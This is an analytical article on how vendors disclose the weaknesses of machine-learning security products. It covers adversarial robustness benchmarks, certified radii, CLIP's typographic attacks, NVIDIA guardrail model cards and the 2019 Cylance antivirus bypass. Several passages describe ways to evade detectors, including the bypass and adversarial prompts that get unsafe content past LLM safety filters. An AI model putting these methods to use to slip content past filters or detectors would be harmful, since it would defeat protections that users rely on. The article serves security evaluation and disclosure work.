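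The same design and training method, published by Wang and others in 2023, appears near the top of both tables. The entries have different clean accuracies, 93.25% and 95.54%, so they are separate models, each trained for its own test. A vendor who quotes both scores for "our method" would be combining results from two models, and no customer could install a single model that has both scores.

Robust accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. The best score on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, is 42.66% at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. The best score on ImageNet is 59.68% at 4/255, half that radius. Progress has slowed. The leading L-infinity score on CIFAR-10 rose from about 66% in 2020 to 71% in 2023 and 74% in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 2024 model first.

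Results against several norms at once are lower again. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) improves on two earlier methods, but its model withstands L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together on only 18.23% of CIFAR-100 images. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories, the figure is 39.65%, compared with a clean accuracy of 73.58%. An attacker can use a different norm from the one in the vendor's report, so these lower figures are closer to what a security customer needs.

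### A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof

Testers measured all the robust accuracies so far by running certain attacks and counting the images on which they failed. A better attack might succeed on some of those images, so a measured score is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy.

Measured accuracy can differ noticeably even between standard attacks. In a demonstration for RobustBench, Croce and colleagues attacked one model on 50 images. A simple attack left it with 58% accuracy, while a stronger combination of attacks left it with 52%. For another model in the ranking, the developers had reported 58%, but AutoAttack, the benchmark's standard set of four attacks, reduced this to 53.42%.

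Some defences seem much more robust than they are. Tramèr and Boneh trained a model for handwritten digits against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks, and it seemed to resist the gradient-based attacks used in training. But the model had learned to ignore small values, which left those attacks without a useful gradient even though harmful changes still existed. Under attacks that don't need gradients, its accuracy was only about 50%. RobustBench reduces the risk of overestimating robustness by excluding most defences that rely on randomness or give attackers no gradient. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

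A certified radius is a stronger kind of result. It is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size, including one that nobody has thought of yet, can alter the model's answer for a particular image. Cohen and colleagues proved such a guarantee for a method called randomized smoothing, which works in three steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for every value.
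2. Run an ordinary classifier on all the copies.
3. Return the label that the classifier chooses most often.

Let p_A be the probability that the classifier chooses the most common label for a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the second most common. The answer then cannot change for any alteration with an L2 norm below

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normally distributed number falls with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With only two labels, p_B equals 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and p_A is 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

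The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, and the classifier gives the top label to 90% of them. In the worst case, the other 10% all lie beyond a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64. An attacker who moves the image straight towards that boundary has to cover the whole distance before half of the cloud crosses it and the majority changes. Any other arrangement is at least as hard for the attacker. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

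The radius grows as the classifier becomes more consistent. At a top-class probability of 0.99 it would be about 1.16, and at 0.6 only 0.13. More noise also increases the radius if the probabilities stay the same, but they usually don't, because heavy noise hides the object in the picture. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a model with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3 they could certify only 12%, using a model with 44% clean accuracy. These results are from 2019, but they illustrate how much accuracy a model can lose in exchange for a guarantee.

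A certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network and the tester estimates them from samples. It guarantees that the model's answer stays the same within the radius, but that answer may be incorrect. The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so it doesn't cover the faster original if the vendor ships that instead. Because the radius is measured in the L2 norm, the certificate doesn't guarantee anything about a large change to one part of the image.

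For a given model and radius, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure and the measured one. The gap can be wide. Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 2, while Croce and Hein measured 40.5% at the same radius, though the comparison is rough because they used different models. A vendor who writes "40% robust" without saying whether the figure is certified or measured leaves out important information.

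### What OpenAI published about CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, is a well-documented case of a vendor publicising a weakness in its own image model. OpenAI's *CLIP* code page says the company trained the model on pairs of images and text. A user supplies a picture and some possible descriptions, and CLIP scores how well each description fits the picture. Anyone can therefore build an image classifier by writing a list of labels, without training a model.

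CLIP also reads text inside images, which makes it vulnerable to typographic attacks. If somebody sticks a handwritten note that says "iPod" on an apple, the model may classify the apple as an iPod. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of what individual parts of CLIP respond to, describes these attacks. Chelsea Voss, one of the researchers, confirmed that they were real and also found examples "in-the-wild". The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* adds that the word "pizza" made the model classify a dog as a pizza, and that all the research used one of the smaller CLIP models.

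*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a page of reading notes by Hasnain with the same title as the study, quotes OpenAI's view that such attacks are "far from simply an academic concern". The company added that photographs of handwritten text could often fool the model. A customer can understand this disclosure without mathematics and test it with a pen. An attacker can do the same, but the trick is simple enough that other people would probably have found it soon.

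A robustness figure for small changes would not have covered the weakness that lets a note make a model label an apple an iPod. Suppose the note fills a tenth of an ImageNet-sized picture and changes each value there by 0.5. The L2 norm of the change is about 61, roughly 20 times the radius of 3 that researchers often use for such images. A model could therefore have perfect certified accuracy at that radius and still mislabel the apple.

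The model card restricts use much more broadly. OpenAI's card for one version of CLIP, on Hugging Face's *clip vit base patch32* page, lists AI researchers as the intended users and puts any deployed use out of scope. The card for another version, also on Hugging Face, specifies that this covers both commercial and non-commercial use, and it discourages even image search in a constrained environment. Under these terms, using CLIP as released to screen uploads or guard a building is out of scope.

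OpenAI can do little to enforce the restriction, because its code lets anyone download the model. The restriction also treats all deployments alike, so a developer who goes ahead anyway can't learn from it why searching a private photo album is less risky than filtering images that strangers have an incentive to disguise. The findings on typographic attacks are more useful for judging the risk of a particular use, if the developer finds them.

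The code page gives no accuracy under attack, but it states that CLIP matches the original ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In RobustBench, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.52% to 0% under attack at an L-infinity radius of 4/255. CLIP's result could differ, but equal accuracy on unaltered images is no reason to expect it to resist attack. A public notice about this weakness covers all models trained by gradient descent.

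### What a complete disclosure contains

A vendor can fit the essential facts about a norm-bounded test into two sentences. For the L-infinity model that Croce and Hein tested, they could read as follows:

> On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy falls from 90.7% to 65.6% when an attacker with full access to the model changes each colour value by up to 8/255. We measured this with two gradient-based attacks, so a stronger attack may reduce accuracy further.

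This disclosure gives the norm, the radius, the attack, the attacker's knowledge, and the model's accuracy before and after the attack. A customer who lacks any of these can easily misread the result. If the vendor omits the radius, for instance, the customer can't tell whether it was so small that almost any model would pass.

Reporting accuracy at a single radius can still mislead. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 hardened models and found that the rankings changed at radii other than the usual one. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places. Scionis and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of accuracy against the size of the change. The curve would also help a customer whose attackers don't care whether the change is visible. Scionis and colleagues note that existing benchmarks don't cover sparse changes,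 which affect only a few values, so a vendor may have to run those tests itself.

The attacker's knowledge affects how a customer should use the figure. Assuming full access is realistic for a model that anyone can download, but cautious for one that runs on the vendor's own servers. In the second case, the vendor could add a result for an attacker who can only submit images, though that result would no longer apply if the model leaked.

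Hardening a model usually makes it worse at its normal job, so the "before" figure needs context too. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same design. Where an exact match was available, clean accuracy was lower by an average of 4.0 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models hardened against L2 changes and 7.9 points for those hardened against L-infinity changes. On CIFAR-100 the average loss was 14.0 points. The operator of a moderation service that handles millions of harmless images a day might reasonably decide that the extra mistakes would do more harm than the attacks.

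Security customers need a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, as they do with malware detectors. The standard test counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker, so mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as much as mistaking a weapon for an umbrella. A customer who filters violent images mainly needs to know how often an attacker can make one look harmless. Attackers may sometimes also want the opposite error, for example to get a rival's harmless pictures removed.

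Even a complete report on norm-bounded changes leaves out many other ways an image can change. Croce and Hein also tested models against patches, in which the attacker can alter a small area freely. A model hardened against L-infinity changes fell from 81.9% accuracy on clean images to 21.6%, while an ordinary model fell to 8.1%. The hardening helped, but not nearly enough for a customer to rely on it. Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity model scored 71.0% against L-infinity changes alone, but 8.7% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between an L-infinity change and a shift of up to three pixels combined with a rotation of up to 30 degrees.

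Some of these failures occur without an attacker. In a RobustBench demonstration with simulated heavy fog, an ordinary model labelled 74.4% of images correctly, while three models hardened against L-infinity changes labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable example, because hardening does help on average across the benchmark's kinds of image damage. A company buying a camera system for a harbour would still want to know about this weakness.

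Changes to real objects are harder to measure because the attacker doesn't control the final image. Distance, lighting and camera angle alter how a sticker or a handwritten note appears. A change with a large L2 norm can also still look ordinary to a person, as a note on an apple does. A disclosure of such a weakness is most informative when it describes what the testers put in front of the camera, under what conditions, and how often the model was wrong.

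## What vendors write about their models' limits

The sample disclosures for packed files and altered images each fit in a paragraph. NVIDIA and the security company Trellix both publish documents with a place to describe such limits. Some of the limits they list are specific enough to act on, but others would apply to any detector.

### Trellix's data sheet

Vendors rarely reveal what kind of model their proprietary products contain, but Trellix's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Data Sheet* (2026) names the methods used in two malware detectors. One uses XGBoost and RandomForest, and the other, Malware Guard, uses LightGBM. All three methods combine many decision trees. Another module, ML Protect, calculates a score from a file's features and compares it with a fixed threshold.

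A buyer can learn little about a model's errors from these names. The LightGBM detector that Gibert and colleagues tested caught nearly all the malware packed with UPX but almost none packed with Hyperion, although its training data included both kinds. Trellix's detector could do much better or worse, depending on its training files and threshold, and Trellix gives no details of either.

Trellix gives customers one general statement about its systems' limits. The company writes that there are "inherent limitations" to the systems' ability to detect every threat, because attackers keep changing their methods, and it refers readers to its website for more. The statement covers only missed attacks, not false alarms on harmless software, which packing can cause even when no attacker is involved. It also doesn't name any file types that the detectors handle badly.

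Trellix also writes that it tests its models comprehensively for evasion and for data poisoning (tampering with the training examples). It gives no threat model, attack or success rate, so a customer can't tell how demanding the tests are. Trellix says it monitors false positive and false negative rates, so it does have figures that would help. Its full technical documentation covers each system's limitations and test results, but Trellix keeps this confidential and offers it only to regulators who request it.

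The secrecy may be meant to keep detailed error rates from helping attackers, but it probably harms customers more than it hinders a determined attacker. The product that contains Malware Guard also protects computers with no network connection, so the detector must be able to run on a customer's own machine. An attacker who gets a copy can try one packer after another until a file passes. Customers could run the same experiment, but most lack the malware and staff.

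Trellix emphasizes human review. Its products show confidence scores, and the customer's analysts can correct automated decisions, which typically quarantine data or revoke someone's access. This protects against false alarms if analysts have time to review them. It helps much less with missed malware, because analysts may never see a file that the detector passes.

The most specific failure condition in the data sheet is in the description of the Trellix firewall's adaptive mode. This mode permits all traffic that doesn't match an existing blocking rule, then creates new rules that allow it. An administrator can infer that a new kind of attack would get through and might be allowed from then on. Trellix presents the mode as a convenience and gives no warning about it.

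### NVIDIA's fields for limitations and risks

NVIDIA uses an extended model card with fixed fields, so a buyer can compare the same field across products. NVIDIA's *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++* says that the company developed the format in 2020 and added four parts to the usual card: bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security. The fields include technical limitations, potential known risks and use case restrictions. Many of NVIDIA's security models are guardrails, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

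NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* is a guardrail that looks for jailbreaks, prompts worded to make a language model ignore its safety rules. In the technical limitations section of the model card, NVIDIA writes that the model makes errors on less than 1% of the examples in its evaluation. The results table on the same card lists a false positive rate of 0.42% and a false negative rate of 4.35%, which means the detector misses about one jailbreak in 23.

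Both statements can be correct, though they look contradictory. The card also gives an F1 score of 0.9601, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of jailbreaks the detector catches. Together, the three figures imply that only about 10% of the test prompts were jailbreaks. Out of 10,000 such prompts, the detector would miss about 45 of 1,040 jailbreaks and wrongly flag about 38 of 8,960 harmless prompts, for a total of 83 errors, or 0.8%. The overall rate is low mainly because most of the prompts were harmless, so it is a poor guide to how the detector would perform against an attacker who sends only jailbreaks.

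The rest of that field is more useful, because NVIDIA limits its claim of good performance to "many current public jailbreak attacks" and states that it validated the model on English prompts. A company with Spanish-speaking customers then knows it has to run its own test. In the field for known risks, NVIDIA adds only that the model may miss jailbreaks or raise false alarms, which any buyer would assume.

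NVIDIA gives a franker warning on the cards for two other models, *Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2* and *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*. Both are language models that label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. NVIDIA warns that an attacker can jailbreak either filter by hiding unsafe content inside an adversarial prompt, so that the filter labels it safe. On the second card, NVIDIA attributes this to the model's "nature as an LLM" (large language model). A buyer learns what kind of attack works, which error it causes and that the next version will probably have the same problem.

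NVIDIA writes that it tested both filters against jailbreaks, but neither model card gives a success rate for attacks aimed at its filter. The V2 card lists jailbreak resilience among its metrics but refers readers to a paper for test results. The other card gives scores from 67 to 95 on five public test collections, without identifying any of them as such an attack.

The warning is also missing from some cards where it should apply. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, from November 2025, describes another filter built on a language model. The known risks it lists are poor performance on kinds of harm that were rare in the training data, and ordinary false positives and negatives. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* screens images as well as text. The only technical limitation on its card is that the model accepts only one image at a time, and the only specific risk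 is that it may perform poorly on synthetic images. Neither field mentions images altered to fool the filter, although small changes defeat ordinary image classifiers almost completely.

These four cards contain no evidence that the last two filters are harder to fool, though a buyer comparing the cards might conclude that they are. When a vendor discloses a shared weakness on only some of its products' cards, those products look worse than the others.

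A model card's test results sometimes show more about the model's weaknesses than the fields for limits do. The card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* filter lists an accuracy of 0.55 and an F1 score of 0.71 on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of prompts with images. Those scores would be consistent with every prompt being harmful and the filter missing 45% of them. The evaluation section doesn't comment on this, and few buyers would work it out.

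NVIDIA reported false alarms much better on the same card. It ran the filter on three general collections that it assumed contained only harmless examples. The filter flagged 0.1% of the science diagrams, 3% of the exam questions and 6% of the scanned documents. An insurance company that screens scanned claims can expect about 60 false alarms per 1,000 documents if its documents resemble the test set. Customers can use such figures to estimate staff costs before buying.

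### Why limits go undocumented

Most model makers publish less than NVIDIA does. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published a study of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. They counted how often developers had filled in each section that the site recommends. About three quarters of the cards had a section on training, but only about one in six had a section on limitations.

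The count includes any card with a section on limits, even if the section says only "may produce false positives", so the share of cards with useful information about limits is probably lower still. The study covers models of every kind, many of them from researchers and hobbyists, so the share among security vendors could be higher or lower.

The gap exists because developers can copy their training settings from a file, but to describe a limit they have to think of a condition that might cause failures, collect examples and run a test. The resulting paragraph may also put customers off. There is some reassurance on this in the study, where Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. They didn't isolate the effect of the limitations section, though, and people who download free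 models have less reason to be cautious than a company buying protection.

Automation can fill in model cards faster, but it can't supply results from tests that no one ran. NVIDIA offers a toolkit that reads a model's code and documentation and writes a card in about a minute. In NVIDIA's own tests, it completed 91% of the fields, and 76% of those were accurate. When NVIDIA removed the documentation and left only the code, completion fell to 61% and accuracy fell to 28%, although the accuracy measure was stricter.

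NVIDIA writes that the toolkit marks a field as "not found" instead of guessing, but its accuracy was 76%, so about a quarter of the completed fields were still wrong. Code is also a poor source for known weaknesses. It can show that a detector uses LightGBM, but not that the detector flags most harmless files from a particular packer.

### Two earlier releases

Some security companies have published far more than a model card. In December 2020, Sophos and ReversingLabs released SOREL-20M, a collection of data on about 20 million Windows programs. It included roughly 10 million malware samples, which the companies had altered so they wouldn't run, and some baseline detectors trained on the data.

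Sophos argued publicly that the release would help defenders more than attackers. It accepted that a skilled attacker might restore some samples or learn techniques from them, but said that restoring them would take time and knowledge, and that attackers already had easier and cheaper sources of malware.

This argument is convincing for the samples but less complete for the baseline detectors, because anyone can practise on a published model with full access to it. An attacker would still have to find out whether a trick that fools the baseline also fools a commercial product, and the 2018 EMBER release had already included a similar baseline. The extra help to attackers was therefore probably small.

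Kaspersky was more direct in 2021, when its researchers published attacks on the company's own machine learning detectors and discussed ways to protect them. Outsiders can learn from a published attack what the testers were willing to change in a file and how they judged success. Trellix's statement about evasion testing omits both. Neither release is evidence about the companies' current products, but both show that security vendors could publish such material and stay in business.

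### A security section and a scope field

Appel argued in 2025 that every model card should have a security section, which the original format by Mitchell and colleagues lacks. Appel concedes that attackers could also read that section.

How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on how specific it is. NVIDIA warns that adversarial prompts can fool a language model, which attackers already know. If a vendor states that its malware detector misses 90% of files altered with a particular tool, that might save an attacker an afternoon of experiments. An attacker could use a working prompt or a finished malicious file directly. Buyers mainly need to know under what conditions the model fails and how often, so a vendor can leave out the working example without making the disclosure much less useful.

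A bigger problem with the proposal is that vendors could add the heading without putting useful content under it. Trellix's data sheet has a section on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity with no test results. NVIDIA's cards already have a "Safety & Security" part, with fields for the model's application, its effect on physical safety or human life, use restrictions, and restrictions on the model and its data. None of these fields is for results under attack. Appel's section would need required entries, such as the threat model, the attack, and the error rates before and after the attack.

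In the other proposal, Huzaifa Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat suggested in 2024 that cards should have a "scope" field, where the maker would list known issues it cannot or does not intend to fix. People who find flaws could check the field before reporting one, and buyers would learn which weaknesses will remain. NVIDIA's remark about the nature of language models would fit well there.

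A vendor could list every inconvenient weakness as a known limit, then dismiss every report as out of scope. The CVE rules on "inherently imperfect detection" already give malware vendors some room to do this. One safeguard would be to make vendors separate the weaknesses they can't fix from those they have decided not to fix.

Extra training made Gibert and colleagues' detector clearly more accurate on files packed with Enigma but did not solve the problem with Hyperion. A vendor that puts Enigma out of scope has therefore made a business decision, and a customer could reasonably push back. A buyer who reads that Hyperion is out of scope should plan for another form of protection.

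### What the restriction fields contain

A buyer would look for uses to avoid in the use case restrictions field of NVIDIA's model cards. The table shows the contents of this field on seven cards, including those for two more guardrails. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail* screens prompts for a system that generates simulated worlds, and NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control* checks whether a user's message stays on the topics that a chatbot's operator allows. The image filter's entry comes from the safety section of its card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety*.

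| Model | What it screens | Contents of the restriction field |
|---|---|---|
| nemoguard-jailbreak-detect | Jailbreak attempts | An NVIDIA licence |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | Text | Meta's Llama 3.1 licence |
| llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 | Text in several languages | NVIDIA trial terms, an NVIDIA licence, Meta's Llama 3.1 licence |
| Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B | Text, under the customer's own rules | An NVIDIA licence, Google's terms and prohibited use policy for Gemma |
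| Nemotron 3 Content Safety | Text and images | Two NVIDIA licences, Google's terms and prohibited use policy for Gemma |
| Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail | Prompts for generating simulated worlds | An NVIDIA licence, Meta's Llama 2 licence |
| llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control | Off-topic messages | Only for text-based topic and dialogue moderation in task-oriented dialogue agents |

Six of the seven fields contain only references to licences, terms and policies. The seven cards are not a random sample, so the share across all of NVIDIA's cards could differ. The references matter because the documents they point to can ban particular uses, but readers can learn little about where a model fails from a list of banned uses. For example, NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI* terms prohibit illegal surveillance and the illegal collection of biometric information, which the law already forbids and which are unrelated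 to the model's accuracy.

The number of documents is a problem too. A developer has to read four of them to learn the restrictions on the image filter. NVIDIA (2026) intends its synthetic video detector for general users but attaches three licences to it, and someone checking one suspicious clip is unlikely to open any of them.

The topic filter is the exception because its field states a real limit. A developer who reads it knows not to rely on the model to catch malware or violent pictures. The filter's field for technical limitations is more helpful, though. NVIDIA trained the filter on nine subject areas, including banking, health and travel, and recommends thorough testing before using it on others, so a developer building an assistant for a garden centre knows to test it first.

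### Who can enforce a restriction

When a vendor merely states that a use is out of scope, or gives deployment advice such as a recommendation to test a filter on new subjects, nobody makes the customer comply unless its own managers or insurers insist. Otherwise, customers comply only if they want the product to work.

The maker of a model can enforce its rights under a licence only if it finds out about a breach, and a company that downloads a filter can run it without contacting NVIDIA again. Responsibility may also be split among several firms, each of which can reasonably expect another to act. Meta or Google may hold the rights in the model that an NVIDIA filter builds on. Hive's *Deepfake Image Detection* is available in NVIDIA's catalogue under Hive's terms, with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it.

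Limits on access, such as a cap on queries, work differently because the maker can enforce them technically. They slow down both attackers who need many attempts and honest researchers who want to test the product, although attackers may get around the limits by opening more accounts or practising on a similar public model.

Licences do little against attackers. A criminal who sends a packed program to a Trellix customer has never agreed to anything with Trellix, so the contract binds only the customer. Somebody who downloads an open filter to practise on it does accept a licence, but the maker can't see what happens afterwards. An access form such as Meta's records whatever the applicant chooses to enter. A person who already risks prison for fraud or computer intrusion also has little reason to worry about breaching a licence.

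### Liability or guidance

If restrictions don't stop attackers, they may exist mainly to protect the vendor. The wording gives this view some support. Trellix ends its data sheet with a notice that the information is not a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. In a paragraph repeated across its model cards, NVIDIA calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility" and asks developers to ensure the model suits their industry and deal with unforeseen misuse. In its general terms, it also encourages customers to tell their own users about a product's limitations. A vendor can cite such sentences after a failure to argue that the customer should have checked. Whether a court would agree depends on the contract and local law. European law also adds disclosure duties.

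Vendors have good reason to print the licence on a model card, since a company has to know whether it may use the model commercially. NVIDIA surveyed developers and found that performance and licensing were the two things they most wanted to see on a card. But the licence alone doesn't adequately answer a question about unsuitable uses, and the developers also wanted more information about safety and security.

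A sentence that protects the vendor can also inform the buyer, so the vendor's motive matters less than whether buyers can recognise the stated condition in their own plans. Buyers can check their plans against "Validated on English prompts" or a list of nine subject areas. They can't do the same with a request to meet the requirements of "the relevant industry" until they work out what those requirements are. OpenAI's restriction on CLIP has a similar defect because it rules out every deployment.

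On the NVIDIA cards, most of the sentences that meet this standard are in the fields for limitations and risks. A bank that plans to screen Spanish messages with the jailbreak detector would find a reason to test it first in the remark about English prompts. The restriction field contains only a requirement to abide by the licence.

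## Two findings against deployed malware detectors: Cylance and Gmail

A vendor has less control over disclosure when someone else finds a way past its product than when it writes its own model card. In July 2019 the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber published a bypass of Cylance's antivirus software without telling the company first. In October 2025 a group that included Google employees described an attack on part of Gmail's malware screening, after Google had installed a defence.

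### A detector that trusted one game too much

Traditional antivirus software looks for signatures, which are traces of malware that somebody has already analysed. Cylance sold its product, CylancePROTECT, as a way to stop depending on signatures. Its machine learning model scored each program from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance trained the model on about a billion files and said it could detect malware two years before anyone wrote it. BlackBerry had recently bought the company for $1.4 billion.

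Skylight Cyber obtained a copy of Cylance's malware detector and studied how its model scored programs. The firm's blog post *Cylance, I Kill You!* (18 July 2019) reported that the product kept a short list of trusted programs, including a popular video game, and that the main model was strongly biased towards that game. A malicious program with enough features typical of the game could score as harmless, whatever else it contained. Adding such features raised the score of WannaCry, the ransomware that hit British hospitals in 2017, from −1,000 to 545.

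Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, told Vice that the bias existed because the detector had been raising false alarms on games. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, said it was "entirely possible" that the model had overestimated how harmless such features were. If Ashkenazy was right, Cylance had reduced its false positive rate in an unusually risky way. Raising the alarm threshold would have let more malware through, but attackers couldn't easily have predicted which. The bias let them get almost any malware past the detector.

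### 83% or 50%

Skylight tried the bypass on 384 malicious files. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance’s AI-Based Antivirus* reported a success rate of over 83%, or about 320 files. A stronger version of the attack got 88.54% of the files through. The bypass also worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. Cylance later reported a 50% success rate from its own tests.

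Cylance didn't publish the files or settings behind its figure, so the gap is hard to explain. The company may have used different malware, a different version of the product or a weaker form of the attack. The gap matters less to customers than it seems, because even if each malicious program had only a 50% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker with four would have a 94% chance of getting at least one through. This assumes that the programs' chances are independent.

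Cylance also disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as "universal", saying that it defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only "in certain circumstances". Strictly speaking, Cylance was right, since some of the altered files still triggered an alarm. But Skylight had also run altered malware on virtual machines protected by CylancePROTECT, and the product didn't stop it. Permeh said that the product also used signatures and fixed rules, but that the model's classification took precedence. The bypass worked on one file in two, which is probably much more often than a customer would expect from the phrase "certain circumstances".

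### From the post to the patch

Cylance at first told SecurityWeek that the bypass was "unvalidated" and that the researchers might have misconfigured the product. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution* reports that the company had changed its position by the end of 18 July. In a notice to customers, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem and promised an automatic update within days.

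On Sunday 21 July the company announced a solution. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) listed three changes:

- It added checks for tampering to the software that extracts features from a file.
- It adjusted the model to notice when a few features had a disproportionate influence on the score.
- It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

The company had already applied the scoring changes on its own servers, but customers' computers would get a new version only "in the next few days". SecurityWeek's headline, *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, reflects both parts of the announcement.

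Ashkenazy had expected a real solution to take much longer. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, he said that Cylance could quickly block the particular trick, but that attackers would easily get around the block. Removing the bias would require choosing new features, retraining the model and testing it thoroughly. He also doubted the company could do this without bringing back the false alarms on games. Cylance did remove some features, as he had recommended, but it published no error rates from before and after the change. Customers therefore couldn't tell how much protection they had gained or whether false alarms had increased.

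### "Fully remediated"

On 1 August, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes advisories about flaws in many companies' products, issued vulnerability note VU#489481, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The note includes a statement from Cylance calling the vulnerability "fully remediated". Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder, who wrote the note, disagreed. They expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular bypass and make similar ones harder to find, but judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering".

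Spring and Householder hadn't tested the patched product. They based their judgement on Cylance's model being a neural network, a type of model that researchers had repeatedly fooled in face recognition and self-driving cars. They acknowledged that they knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder. The later experiments by Aghakhani and colleagues support their judgement, since added harmless content also fooled a classifier that wasn't a neural network.

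Cylance's statement is accurate only if "the vulnerability" means the bypass that Skylight had found. The company was more careful in its own announcement of 21 July, where it wrote that attackers would keep looking for new vulnerabilities and that models need periodic retraining. A security team that read only the vendor statement might have considered the matter resolved and missed the reason to change its defences given in the rest of the note.

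CERT/CC advised customers to add other protections as well as the patch. For example, a company could have its email server, web proxy or network monitoring system check files before they reached a computer with Cylance. This approach, called defence in depth, helps against bypasses that nobody has published yet. CERT/CC similarly advised makers of security products to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with publicly available attack tools. It also warned that Skylight's method of studying the product would probably work on competitors' products.

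CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* referred users to both the CERT/CC note and Cylance's announcement, but didn't mention that the two differed on whether the problem was over.

In September, BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that an outside testing firm, SE Labs, had altered common malware with Skylight's technique and several others, and that the latest version of CylancePROTECT detected every variation. This is good evidence that the original bypass no longer worked on that version, but weaker evidence against CERT/CC's prediction. Cylance had requested the test, and its summary omits the number of files, a description of the additional techniques, and whether SE Labs studied the new model from the inside, as Skylight had studied the old one and as a determined attacker would.

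### Whether Skylight should have warned the company

Shahar Zini, Skylight's chief technology officer, told SecurityWeek that the firm considered its finding a bypass, not a software vulnerability, and that researchers less often disclose bypasses to the vendor in advance. Ashkenazy gave SearchSecurity the same reason. He added that the research was about the idea of relying purely on AI, and that Cylance "just happened to be the test subject". Skylight had also tried to get a rival product from CrowdStrike but found it harder to obtain, so Cylance received the bad publicity partly because its software was easy to download.

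Skylight's classification is defensible because the note has no CVE identifier, and today's CVE rules would normally exclude a new way to evade imperfect detection. But Cylance called the problem a vulnerability in its announcement, and CERT/CC treated it as one. The label is also a poor guide to whether a private warning is worthwhile. Cylance fixed its servers within three days of the post, so two weeks of private notice would have protected nearly all its customers and delayed the public debate very little.

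In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) called the way Skylight had published its finding "completely irresponsible" and thought the firm had gained attention but lost credibility. Cylance was more polite and only encouraged researchers to contact it directly.

Skylight reduced the risk by withholding the name of the game and the exact material it had used, details it gave Cylance after publishing. But the post described the investigation at length, and Ashkenazy said the whole project, including the writing, had taken about a week. A skilled attacker with the post as a guide might have repeated the work in a few days, roughly when the patch was reaching customers. Withheld details probably protect customers for less time now. According to Elze in *The Defensive Stack Is Exposed*, AI models have cut the time needed to reverse-engineer such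 products from weeks to days.

Skylight's later conduct is harder to defend. In July, Zini had said that the firm did not intend to publish the information needed to carry out the bypass. On 7 September, Skylight presented its findings at a conference in Sydney and published that information in an update. It also reported in the update that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition and that it hadn't been able to verify the fix in the business edition. Home users, the customers least likely to have a second layer of protection, therefore faced a complete public bypass without a patch. Cylance shares the blame because it had known about the problem for seven weeks and had told CERT/CC it was fully fixed.

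### The model that sorts Gmail's attachments

Gmail uses several scanners that specialise in different kinds of file, and a model called Magika helps choose between them. Magika identifies a file's type, such as PDF, spreadsheet or program, but doesn't detect malware. If it gets the type wrong, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to find any malware in it.

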